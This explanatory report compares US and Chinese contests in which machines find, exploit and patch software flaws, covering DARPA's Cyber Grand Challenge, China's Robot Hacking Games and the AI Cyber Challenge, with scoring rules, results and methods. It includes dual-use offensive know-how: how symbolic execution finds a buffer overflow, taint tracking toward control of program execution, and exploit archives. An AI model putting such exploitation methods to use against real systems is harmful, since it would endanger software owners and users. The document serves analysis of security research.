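# US and Chinese competitions to automate vulnerability discovery: the AI Cyber Challenge and the Chinese contests

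## Automated bug finding and DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, 2014–2016

Since 2014 the United States and China have both held contests in which computers, with no human help, search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker make a program do something its owner did not intend. Many of the machines also write attacks that use these flaws, and patches that remove them while keeping the program working. Analysts study the contests for signs of which country leads in automating this work. In *Robot Hacking Games*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary (2021) used the contests to ask whether the United States was investing enough to keep any lead it had over China.

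Better evidence is hard to find because intelligence agencies and companies keep their best tools secret, and an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software has good reason not to disclose it. In a contest, the organizers score every entrant on the same task under the same rules. Similarly, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wrote in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) that hacking contests already rated human experts on their ability to find security weaknesses. However, a contest measures only those who enter, and only on the task the organizers set.

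### Finding, exploiting and patching

Cary calls discovery, exploitation and patching the "vulnerability lifecycle". After someone finds a flaw, an attacker can write an exploit, which uses the flaw to break in, and a defender can write a patch. Both need to know about the flaw first, so the same bug finder can help a company fix its product or help an intruder break into it. The intruder gains most from a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, because no patch exists.

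Most of the automated bug finding in the Cyber Grand Challenge came from two techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path.

Suppose a program reads a message whose first four bytes state the length of the rest. The program rejects the message if the stated length is wrong. Otherwise it copies the rest into a 64-byte space without checking that it fits. The vulnerability is that anything longer than 64 bytes overruns the space. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, only one of which is right for a given message. A fuzzer that tries 1,000 random values a second would need about 50 days on average to get past the check. A symbolic executor treats the stated length L and the real length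 n as unknowns and derives two conditions from the program's code: L = n to pass the check, and n > 64 to overrun the space. A solver immediately returns L = 65 and n = 65, and a message with those values triggers the flaw.

The solver struggles with large programs because each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, so thirty branches in a row can produce about a billion. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by finalists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes how the team combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Their fuzzer altered inputs and kept those that reached new parts of the program. Their symbolic executor retraced only those inputs, solved for new ones that would reach code the fuzzer had missed, and passed them back to the fuzzer. All seven finalists used the free fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop.

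### The contest and its scoring

DARPA set out to test whether one machine, which it called a cyber reasoning system, could carry out the whole lifecycle alone. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, 104 teams registered in 2014 and 28 reached the qualifying round, where their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Together, the teams fixed all 590 flaws that the organizers knew of, though no single team fixed them all. Seven teams qualified for the final, and each received $750,000 to prepare.

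The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. It was a game of capture the flag, in which each player defends a server that holds secret data and tries to extract the other players' secrets. DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) required an "air gap" around the machines, with every wireless device removed and every outside cable disconnected. Staff unplugged the teams' cables the day before the final, and DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) records that a DARPA deputy director cut one cable.

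The machines faced 82 sets of programs that DARPA's contractors had written for the event, each with at least one vulnerability planted for entrants to find. The machines received only the compiled programs, not the human-readable source code. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. It had no way to store files and offered seven system calls (the requests a program can make of its operating system), while an ordinary system such as Linux has hundreds. Team Shellphish thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

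Play lasted 96 rounds of about five minutes each, usually with 15 sets of programs in use at a time. Each machine ran its own copy of every program and could submit patches for its copies and attacks on its rivals' copies. An attack had to be a proof of vulnerability, an input or interaction that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. The attack could either crash the rival's program with chosen values in two of the processor's registers, which represented taking control of a computer, or read four bytes from a secret page of memory, which represented stealing data.

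Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, the scoring designers' own account, confirm that the score for each program was a product of three terms. With the factor of 100 that DARPA applied, the score for one program in one round was:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1. The referees measured how many functional tests the program still passed and how much time, memory and file space it used, and they took the worse of the results for function and performance.
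- Security was 2 if no rival broke the program in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke, so it ran from 1 to 2.

A machine whose patched program runs slightly slow might have an availability of 0.95. If no rival breaks that program and the machine's own attack works against two of the six other machines, it scores 100 × 0.95 × 2 × 1.33, or about 253 points. A perfect round would give 400. A machine that does nothing gets 200 if nobody has an attack for the program, and 100 if somebody breaks it.

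Whenever a machine replaced a program with a patched version, the organizers took the program out of play for one round and counted its availability for that round as zero. Meanwhile, rivals could download the new version and look for holes in it. A machine with no attack of its own lost 100 points when it patched a program under attack, then regained 100 in every later round of the attack. Patching a program that nobody could break lost 200 points and earned nothing.

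### Results

| Machine | Team | Points | Program sets broken | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure, a Carnegie Mellon spin-off | 270,042 | 11 | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and the University of Virginia) | 262,036 | 4 | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 | 15 | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 | 6 | none |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu (Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne) | 247,534 | 9 | none |
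| Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho, two people) | 246,437 | 2 | none |
| Crspy | disekt (Athens, Georgia) | 236,248 | 6 | none |

The ranking reflects skill at finding bugs less closely than the prizes suggest. Mechanical Phish broke more programs than any other machine but came third, while Xandra broke four and came second. fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, calculated from DARPA's round-by-round data that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place. Team Shellphish did a similar calculation and got 255,678, also enough for third. Both figures may be somewhat high, since some attacks that failed against patched programs would have worked against an idle machine.

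Inaction helped a machine's score because successful attacks were rare. Price and colleagues report that the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets. Shellphish had expected about 70 percent, so it set its machine to patch everything and lost around 17,000 points to downtime. Shellphish calculated that it would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had patched only after launching its own attacks. Mayhem won even though it landed its last successful attack in round 49 and was idle for much of the second half after a fault.

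This was partly due to a choice the designers made. In the qualifying round, they ran their own attacks against every patched program, and a machine that fixed nothing scored zero. They dropped those attacks for the final because they expected patches to change from round to round, so the only attacks a machine faced came from its competitors.

Mayhem grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues presented the original system, which searched compiled programs for exploitable bugs and produced a working exploit for each one it reported, in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*. ForAllSecure then spent thousands of hours over two years extending it, with much of the effort going into the symbolic executor, according to the company's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*. Even so, Mayhem's co-creator, Brumley (2018), reports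 in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67 percent of its bugs in the contest and symbolic execution 33 percent. He adds that the split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, which often got the search into a promising part of the program, where the fuzzer then found the flaw.

For defense, Mayhem prepared several patches for a program, some adding general protection and others putting safety checks around a particular bug. It replayed tests it had generated to see what each patch broke or slowed. If a patch raised a program's resource use by more than about 5 percent, Mayhem might leave the flawed original in place. It patched only ten programs in the final, which suited a game with so few attacks.

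DARPA (2016) called the event "clear proof of principle", which is fair for programs of this kind. Without human help, machines found, proved and fixed flaws within minutes in software that was new to them. One organizer, in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016), marveled that they had even caught a flaw nobody had planted. But the programs were far smaller than most real network services. Some were so small that one extra page of memory could wipe out a patch's availability score, so the organizers padded each program with a PDF file and some needless arithmetic. Teams learned to strip out the padding and use the room this freed for general-purpose protection, which the designers had hoped to discourage. A patch that held up in this contest is therefore weak evidence that the machine had diagnosed the flaw.

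Schneier notes in *AIs as Computer Hackers* that none of the teams used modern machine learning. The machines could look only for kinds of flaws that people had specified in advance.

### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem competed against 14 human teams in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, the hacker conference held alongside the final. The tournament's organizers had moved the game onto DECREE so that a machine could play. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, told DARPA (2016) that any finish but last "would be shocking".

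Mayhem finished last, with 72,047 points. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, Carnegie Mellon's student team PPP, had 113,555. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), the group that ran the tournament, wrote that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times. Brumley says it was beating some of them on two of the three days, and Cary says its lead came in the first ten hours. Brumley, who also mentored PPP, recalls that the students suspected a line of code was vulnerable but could not exploit it. Mayhem, which could track far more complicated program state than a person can, produced a working attack. The format probably helped the humans as the days went by, because speed counted for less with 8 programs to study than with the 82 in the machines' own final.

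None of this compared the two countries' machines, because all seven finalists came from American or American-led teams. The closest thing to a national comparison that week was between people at DEF CON, where b1o0p finished second. In *Rise of the Machines*, Song Fangrui (宋方睿) describes b1o0p as a joint team with roots at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

### After the contest

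ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a product. Brumley set aside its offensive functions because he thought defense mattered more, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. The company later won a contract to deploy Mayhem on Defense Department systems, and the original machine went to the Smithsonian. Shellphish published all of its code, but warned that Mechanical Phish was a research prototype that could handle Linux programs only if they used just a handful of system calls. Five years after the final, Cary found companies using such tools piecemeal, mostly to find bugs. Nobody yet trusted a machine to patch software by itself, and most exploits still needed a person.

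DARPA did not hold a second Cyber Grand Challenge but divided the research among separate programs. Cary names three: Assured Micropatching; Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security, which brought people back into the process; and Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems. Schneier found the decision inexplicable, because only a contest tests all the steps together and against live opponents. Team Shellphish had expected it, reasoning that DARPA had repeated its self-driving car race only because no car won the first time, whereas the Cyber Grand Challenge had a winner. Cary agrees that grand challenges are meant to be one-off tests, but thinks the split took away a focal point for the field and much of the public incentive to build complete systems. By the time DARPA returned to the format in 2023, with real software and language models, China had been running its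 own contests for six years.

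## China's Robot Hacking Games from 2017

Chinese officials followed the Cyber Grand Challenge from the start. According to Cary, policy publications and industry magazines in China were promoting its importance in 2014, the year DARPA announced it. That year, Xi Jinping said China should become a "cyber powerhouse" (网络强国). The phrase was deliberately vague, and officials spent the next few years working out which technologies it meant.

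One of those officials was Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the lead author of a 2015 government action plan for AI. Cary traces Xu's views to three events in 2016 and 2017. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Mayhem briefly led some of the human teams at DEF CON, and the WannaCry ransomware spread through computers around the world, many of them in China. Xu called Mayhem's performance the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". This was generous to Mayhem, which finished last, whereas AlphaGo won four games out of five. But other Chinese researchers made the same comparison. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2018), one of whom worked at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, titled their survey of the field *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking?*

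In a 2017 article on what China should learn from American work, Xu urged the country to speed up development of "autonomous repair and offensive and defensive robots", meaning cyber reasoning systems. Cary argues that the Communist Party took up this advice in two plans. However, the 2017 AI development plan mentioned only the need to "strengthen AI cybersecurity technology research and development". The three-year plan for 2018 to 2020 listed vulnerability discovery alongside security testing, threat warning, attack detection and emergency response. The passages Cary quotes do not mention exploitation, automatic patching or contests. They are also about AI, but Cary notes that the machines in the early contests, like DARPA's, used no machine learning.

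### The first contest

The International Robot Hacking Game took place in Wuhan in September 2017. Its organizers modeled it closely on DARPA's final, and the teams decorated their server racks with similar lights, colored trim and logos. The scoring and structure differed, but the machines again had to find, exploit and patch flaws. Three government bodies supervised the event: the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service; the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; and the Ministry of Education.

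Nineteen of the 22 teams were Chinese, and the others came from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The winning team, Halfbit, came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Later contests dropped the "international" part.

Cary writes that Halfbit beat a finalist from the Cyber Grand Challenge, but he is more cautious in his endnotes. The American team, Highlander, came from the University of California, Riverside, and no entrant in DARPA's contest had used the name Highlander. Cary found a Riverside computer scientist whose CV listed the Cyber Grand Challenge and inferred that this person probably led Highlander, though he acknowledges that no source directly supports this. Even if he is right, Highlander's machine may not have been the one that competed in Las Vegas, so Halfbit's win is poor evidence that Chinese systems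 had caught up with American ones.

Some of the Chinese entrants had not caught up. A person familiar with the contest told Cary that one team, which did not win, had simply copied code that a Cyber Grand Challenge participant had published.

### How a later contest worked

The fullest technical description is *RHG & AutoPwn Robot*, written in 2021 by a competitor, 0xaww. Each team had its own computer, connected to a powerful server, which connected to the organizers' platform. During setup, all three could communicate. The organizers then cut the connections in stages, and for the match they restored only the one between the server and the platform, so that nobody could help the server from the team's computer.

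The server regularly signaled to the platform that it was still running. It also requested a list of challenges, downloaded the programs and submitted answers. For each challenge, the list gave the network address of a target machine, a link to a compiled copy of the program running there, and the location of a file on the target that held a secret string, called the "flag". The team's system had to find a flaw in its copy of the program, write an exploit, use it on the target and submit the flag. A round lasted about an hour.

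This was a harder test of an exploit than DARPA's in one respect, because the exploit had to retrieve a file and work on ordinary Linux rather than the simplified DECREE. But the machines attacked targets that the organizers ran rather than programs that rivals were defending, and 0xaww describes no patching.

Patching seems to have been dropped from the format early on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues entered a system called AutoDES in contests in 2018 and 2019, and describe it in *Automated Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation in the Internet of Things* (2019). They followed the published design of Shellphish's Mechanical Phish but left out its patching functions to save storage, which they would have been unlikely to do if patches had earned many points. Cary treats all the Chinese contests as tests of the whole vulnerability lifecycle, which fits the 2017 event better than these later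 ones.

AutoPwn, a parallel series within the BCTF hacking contest, was even simpler. In the 2021 event that 0xaww describes, a machine only had to submit an input that crashed the program. The platform started a new round every ten minutes but changed the programs only about every two hours, so 0xaww kept the fuzzers running across rounds.

0xaww's machine looked for flaws with American Fuzzy Lop, the same free fuzzer DARPA's finalists used. It used Zeratool to exploit them, a free exploit generator that struggled with programs stripped of their function names. The alternative was to collect as many old exploits as possible and try them all. According to 0xaww, this often worked very well because so many contests reused old challenges. A machine with a large archive of exploits could therefore score well without any new analysis.

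### What the machines could do

Cary gives almost no performance data, but two of the Chinese teams published some. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) report the better results in *Automatic Software Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Under the Limited Resource Conditions*. Their system, AOTA, ranked first among the machines at BCTF 2018, a contest that Baidu and DEF CON held together in China. AOTA exploited its first program in 99 seconds and had exploited four within three minutes. The human teams at the event took 17 minutes to exploit their first.

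AOTA started with fuzzing, but it also labeled every byte of the input and followed the labeled data through the running program. If labeled data ended up in the address that the program was about to jump to, whoever supplied the input could choose what the program did next. AOTA marked such flaws as potentially exploitable and worked out which input would send the program to attack code. It used symbolic execution for some of this, and trial and error where the program transformed its input in ways that were hard to write as equations. In the trial-and-error method, AOTA raised or lowered one input byte by 1, ran the program again, kept the change that brought the output closest to the target value, and repeated the process.

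The team compared this method with angr, a symbolic execution tool from the Santa Barbara researchers behind Mechanical Phish. Both were tested on a program that decoded hexadecimal text. angr ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte server once the input reached three characters, while AOTA solved inputs of up to ten characters in 20 to 100 seconds, using about 60 megabytes. Three years after the Cyber Grand Challenge, a Chinese team had improved on a leading American tool at this narrow task.

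After the contest, Huang and colleagues ran AOTA for 24 hours on 50 of its programs. AOTA found flaws in 41 of them, judged 26 to be exploitable and produced working exploits for 24. American Fuzzy Lop, a free tool, ran alone for the same time on identical servers and found flaws in 39. AOTA averaged 66 minutes on those 39 programs, while American Fuzzy Lop averaged 121. AOTA's main advantage was in turning flaws into exploits. Its success rate was higher than that of the machines in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which proved flaws in about a quarter of the programs, but the programs and the time allowed were different.

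AutoDES did much worse. It placed seventh in the 2018 Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan and fifth in BCTF-RHG, held in Beijing in 2019. Wang and colleagues report how many programs from each contest it could exploit:

| Type of flaw | Wuhan 2018: programs | Exploited | Beijing 2019: programs | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack overflow | 13 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Format string | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heap overflow | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
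| Integer, protocol or logic | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 6 | 20 | 3 |

The stack is the part of memory where a program stores the location of the instruction to return to after finishing a subtask, so overflowing it can give an attacker direct control. The heap holds data that the program stores as it runs. An attacker usually has to arrange that data carefully before a heap overflow can be exploited, and AutoDES failed on all 17 heap programs. It finished fifth in the national contest after exploiting 15 percent of the programs, nearly all of them through the simpler flaws.

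At least some of the competitors knew these limits. In *漏洞攻防* (2019), a slide presentation for the Chinese security firm DigApis, Zhang Yuntao (张云涛) praises the machines for their speed and low cost, but says they could not fully take over the search for some common flaws, such as errors in a program's logic. He adds that automatic patching could not be a perfect defense and warns that automated bug hunting could cause security accidents.

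### The overseers and the host

Cary counts at least seven contests in China between 2017 and 2021, or at least a dozen if preliminary rounds are counted separately. The contests belonged to several series with different names and rules, including BCTF.

The 13th Bureau and the Ministry of Education were the "steering organizations" for the first three Robot Hacking Games. Cary finds the bureau's motives unclear, because it helps protect government networks while some of its regional offices work with state hackers. He notes that it hosted no contest after late 2018 and suggests it may have taken the research in-house. The paper on AOTA lends this some support, since two of its six authors worked at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Cary, following the intelligence historian Peter Mattis, identifies the center as the 13th Bureau under another name. If this is right,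 people from the bureau that helped steer the early contests also helped develop a leading machine.

Military bodies became more prominent in 2019, when the Cyberspace Administration and the PLA Information Engineering University oversaw the third Qiangwang Cup, a contest for college students. The university belonged to the part of the PLA responsible for military hacking, and Cary thinks it may have wanted recruits who knew the technology. The same year, an article in a Chinese journal on civil-military integration promoted the Robot Hacking Games as a new standard format for hacking contests.

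The Zongheng Cup followed in 2021, and the security firm Qi An Xin announced in March that its team, IQ, had won the robot contest. The event also had a capture-the-flag game in which each team consisted of two people and an automatic system. Cary compares this to DARPA's Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security program and sees the two militaries converging on the same idea.

A little-known state laboratory for information system security managed the Zongheng Cup. Cary says the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees weapons development, runs the laboratory. His evidence is indirect. A 2015 paper lists both the laboratory and the Beijing Institute of System Engineering as author affiliations, and a media report places the institute under the military department that later became the Equipment Development Department. The connection is plausible, but it assumes that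 the laboratory and the institute share more than a few staff and that the institute stayed under that department when the PLA reorganized.

Integrity Tech (永信至诚), a Beijing company, hosted the contests and owned the format as intellectual property. Cary's claim that it hosted all of China's contests can be true only of the Robot Hacking Games proper, because 0xaww's code for AutoPwn connects to a Baidu server. Integrity Tech's shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, on October 19, 2022 (永信至诚, 2022).

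Two years later the FBI and allied agencies accused Integrity Tech of controlling a botnet, a network of hijacked routers, cameras and other devices. The botnet had more than 260,000 devices in June 2024. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the company for supporting the hacking group Flax Typhoon. Integrity Tech rejected the accusation. The allegations make it harder to regard the host as a neutral events company, though they do not concern the contests.

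### Did the contests threaten an American lead?

Cary argues that they might, partly because Xi's goal and the policy plans made automated bug finding a priority. A university or company that could work on it but declined would, in his view, be out of step with the Party. Repeated contests also gave these organizations practice, a place to test their tools, and contacts with one another. The military and intelligence bodies that ran the events could pick out the best tools and people. Meanwhile, the United States held no public contest. Cary concludes that it "may need to invest more" to keep any lead, perhaps through contests with prizes large enough to start companies.

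Cary says teams entered for so little money because of the political mandate. A winner received around $50,000, compared with $250,000 in private-sector contests and $2 million in the Cyber Grand Challenge. He says an American prize that small would not cover the cost of one researcher. The gap was partly due to regulation. In September 2018, the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security told organizers to cut prizes at contests with government involvement. The small prizes are therefore weak evidence that Beijing cared little about the technology. Entering for low pay is not evidence of a strong mandate either, because students and security firms everywhere enter hacking contests for practice and reputation.

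It is harder to show that repetition improved the machines. Cary has no scores that can be compared from year to year. AutoDES did worse on the 2019 programs than on those from 2018. The later set had a wider range of flaws, so the system may not have got worse, but the result is no sign of progress. In 2021, 0xaww was still relying on free tools and old exploits. These are only two competitors, and neither was at the top, but their results are a reason not to assume that seven contests produced steady gains.

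Cary's claim about access is better supported. The oversight of the early contests is well documented, and the authorship of the AOTA paper suggests a closer connection than he knew of. An agency that runs a contest can certainly see who does well. How much it gains depends on how good the tools are, which Cary judges cautiously. As of 2021 he knew of no tool in either country that covered the whole lifecycle, and he expected fuzzers, symbolic execution and exploit generation to advance separately. He also quotes the chief executive of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security firm, who called automated discovery an "assassin's mace", a weapon that lets a weaker side defeat a stronger one. Qihoo 360 sells security products to the state, so its chief executive had reason to promote the technology.

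Schneier similarly wrote in January 2022 that to see a full contest in action, "you have to go to China." By then, however, the machines in at least some Chinese contests did not patch anything or face live opponents, so China had only partly replaced the kind of contest Schneier admired. Cary was still right on the narrower point that China had given its researchers a regular public event to work toward and the United States had not.

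### Human exploit contests and the reporting rules

An iPhone exploit won a prize in 2018 at the first Tianfu Cup, a contest for human hackers. Cary cites a report in MIT Technology Review that the Chinese government took the exploit and used it against Uyghurs, and he thinks the Robot Hacking Games are "likely no different".

*Chrome, Edge, Safari hacked at elite Chinese hacking contest* reports that researchers at the 2019 Tianfu Cup in Chengdu spent two days using zero-days to take over widely used programs, under the same rules as Pwn2Own, the leading international contest of this kind. An intelligence service could use a winning Tianfu exploit almost immediately because it worked on products that millions of people owned, whereas an exploit from a Robot Hacking Game worked only on a program the organizers had prepared for the contest. The state could still gain a method, a tool or a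 recruit from the Robot Hacking Games, but it would need to do much more work to break into anyone's phone.

Chinese researchers used to win regularly at Pwn2Own. In 2018 the government stopped them from competing abroad, and the Tianfu Cup began later that year. The September 2018 notice that limited prizes also directed flaws found at contests in China to the authorities. Broader rules followed in July 2021. Qianxin's *2021 网络安全的上半场* (2021), a newsletter from the firm that won at the Zongheng Cup, explains that they set duties for makers of network products, network operators and anyone who finds, collects or publishes vulnerabilities. Makers must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. Finders generally may not publish details before a patch is available, or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

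These rules took effect on September 1, 2021, so they don't explain why so few scores from the contests before 2021 are public. Since then, a Chinese team whose system finds flaws in real software has had less freedom to show outsiders what the system can do. The rules matter less for synthetic vulnerabilities, which affect no real product.

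## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) on August 9, 2023. As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, machines had to find and patch flaws without human help, but they now received the source code of real open-source projects in C and Java instead of small compiled programs. They could also use US companies' large language models, which generate text and code. The machines no longer attacked one another, and repairing a flaw earned more points than proving it existed.

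DARPA planned to award $29.5 million, including up to $7 million for small businesses, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024). The United States now had the kind of large public contest that Cary had called for in 2021. Seven of the 42 competing teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA (2024) awarded each team $2 million, and the teams then had a year to improve their systems.

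*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Its writers had the organizers' database and the code of all seven finalists. They include organizers and members of three teams, and people from the winning team led the work, so their judgments of the entrants are not independent.

### The final and its scoring

Each challenge contained a project's source code, a deadline, and tools for building and testing the software, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). In a "full scan" the machine had to search the whole project. In a "delta scan" it also received a proposed change to the code and looked for flaws introduced by that change. The scored challenges came with fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed generated inputs to the part of the software being tested. The projects ranged from libexif, a photo-data library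 with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyzer Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

Most of the flaws were synthetic: the organizers had written them into the code. They modeled many on old vulnerabilities but did not reuse the originals, which the language models might have seen in training. Some were easy. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, reviewed the final's curl challenges in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). In one, the organizers had added code that copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking its length. Stenberg thought many modern tools could find such flaws and that future contests should "up their game", though he had not looked closely at the other projects.

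The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each machine could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Online, it could reach only the contest's servers, approved models and whatever it needed to build the software.

DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the score for one challenge as:

score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + assessments + bundles)

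- A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points. It had to crash the program reproducibly.
- A patch earned up to 6 points. It had to fix a flaw and pass tests of the program's normal functions, and the organizers tried it against proofs from every team.
- A report assessment earned up to 1 point. The machine received an alert of the kind that code-checking tools produce and had to say whether the flaw it described was real.
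- A bundle earned up to 7 points for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report about the same flaw. A wrong link turned the points into a penalty of the same size.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value steadily until the deadline, when they were worth half. The accuracy multiplier was 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of a machine's submissions for a given challenge that were accurate. A machine with 90 percent accuracy lost almost none of its score, while one with 40 percent lost 13 percent.

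A machine that proved and patched a flaw halfway through a challenge would get 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for bundling them, or 9 in all. Even if half of its submissions were wrong, it would still keep about 8.4 points after a multiplier of 0.9375. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof, whereas in 2016 patching had often lowered a machine's score.

### The ranking

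The table combines the scoreboard from Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, with spending figures from Zhang and colleagues.

| Team | Machine | Points before penalties | Final points | Accurate submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Atlantis | 393.2 | 392.8 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Buttercup | 220.0 | 219.4 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | RoboDuck | 227.0 | 210.7 | 44% | $31,800 |
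| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | 167.2 | 153.7 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | Artiphishell | 136.0 | 135.9 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | 105.4 | 105.0 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 10.7 | 9.6 | 43% | $7,800 |

Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of inaccurate submissions. It was 7 points ahead before accuracy penalties, which took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits. Theori finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Only 32 percent of its patches were accurate, compared with 79 percent for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's inaccurate patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because its system, RoboDuck, produced patches in parallel without removing duplicates well enough. The percentage therefore makes Theori's patching look weaker overall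 than it was.

Reliability mattered more for the overall ranking. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring. The most likely cause was a Wireshark challenge whose 47 harnesses took up about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster earned more points for proofs than any machine except Atlantis, but it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches.

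Atlantis kept scoring to the end and won the $4 million first prize, though it failed silently on every challenge based on one Java project. Hours before the entry deadline, Team Atlanta had found and fixed an error that kept Atlantis from patching any file with "fuzz" in its path. The organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of earlier projects, though the names in the final turned out not to contain the word. A low score may reflect a crash rather than a lack of skill at finding bugs, so the ranking is a poor guide to the lower-ranked teams' methods.

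### How the leading machines worked

Atlantis consisted of several systems that shared very little, so that a fault in one would not stop the others. One bug finder handled C, another handled Java and a third handled both. The C system altered programs heavily while compiling them, which helped steer its fuzzers toward suspicious code but could break the build. The system that handled both languages left the build unchanged and relied more on language models.

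When a fuzzer stopped reaching new code, a model read the check that was blocking it and wrote an input to get past it, or a short script to generate one. Mechanical Phish had used symbolic execution for this in 2016. Atlantis still used a form of symbolic execution, but Team Atlanta found that even the best existing tools needed a lot of work to handle software of this size.

Atlantis also had AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and code that let them work through a task in many steps. These agents looked for likely flaws in the source code, found an input that reached the suspicious line, and tried to adjust that input to trigger the flaw. Atlantis passed the failed attempts to its fuzzers, since an input that nearly works may need only a small random change.

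For patching, Team Atlanta built six agents and added two existing coding agents. It reasoned that several specialists were easier to build than one agent good at everything, and that models which make different mistakes can make up for each other's failures. Atlantis compiled each patched program, reran its proofs and the project's own tests, and had a language model judge whether the patch dealt with the cause. It stopped at the first patch that passed. Team Atlanta was surprised that small models often did better than large ones on its tasks, perhaps because they did not overthink simple fixes.

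Trail of Bits gave its models less freedom. Its system, Buttercup, broke the work into fixed steps and used language models only where ordinary tools fell short. To patch a flaw, one agent diagnosed it, a second chose a strategy, a third wrote the patch and a fourth reviewed failures. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it thought mid-priced models would be good enough if the steps were small. Buttercup came second and spent less than 40% of what Atlantis did.

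Theori's RoboDuck relied most heavily on agents. It started with a list of possible bugs from language models and a code analyzer, and its agents tried to confirm and repair them. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), RoboDuck turned to conventional fuzzing only when the AI methods failed. It would also submit a patch for a flaw it had not proved, after waiting at least 45 minutes. Team Atlanta considered doing the same but decided against it. Theori's riskier approach produced three correct patches without proofs, which Team Atlanta took as a sign of how well models could understand code without running it.

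### What they found, and why the figures differ

At the awards in August 2025, Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, announced that the machines had found 54 of 70 synthetic vulnerabilities (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). CyberScoop reported those percentages, and a DARPA podcast also gives the total as 70. The organizers later cut the total to 63, so an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 86 percent found and 68 percent patched. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, all in the 48 scored challenges, and leave out five others that had no harnesses. The main text of DARPA's announcement describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws "identified", but that share would be 80 percent.

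In the semifinal, the machines had found 22 of 59 synthetic flaws (37 percent) and patched 15 (25 percent). The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. Part of the improvement was real progress, since the teams had another year of work and better models, but the final also dropped two limits. In the semifinal, a machine could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved, and it ran inside a tightly restricted system.

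The competing systems also found zero-days that the organizers had not planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C projects and 12 in Java projects. It also counted 11 patches, all for Java projects. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 zero-days in ten projects, with 12 patched. DARPA announced its figure while it was still reporting the flaws to the projects' maintainers, so later checking probably explains the difference.

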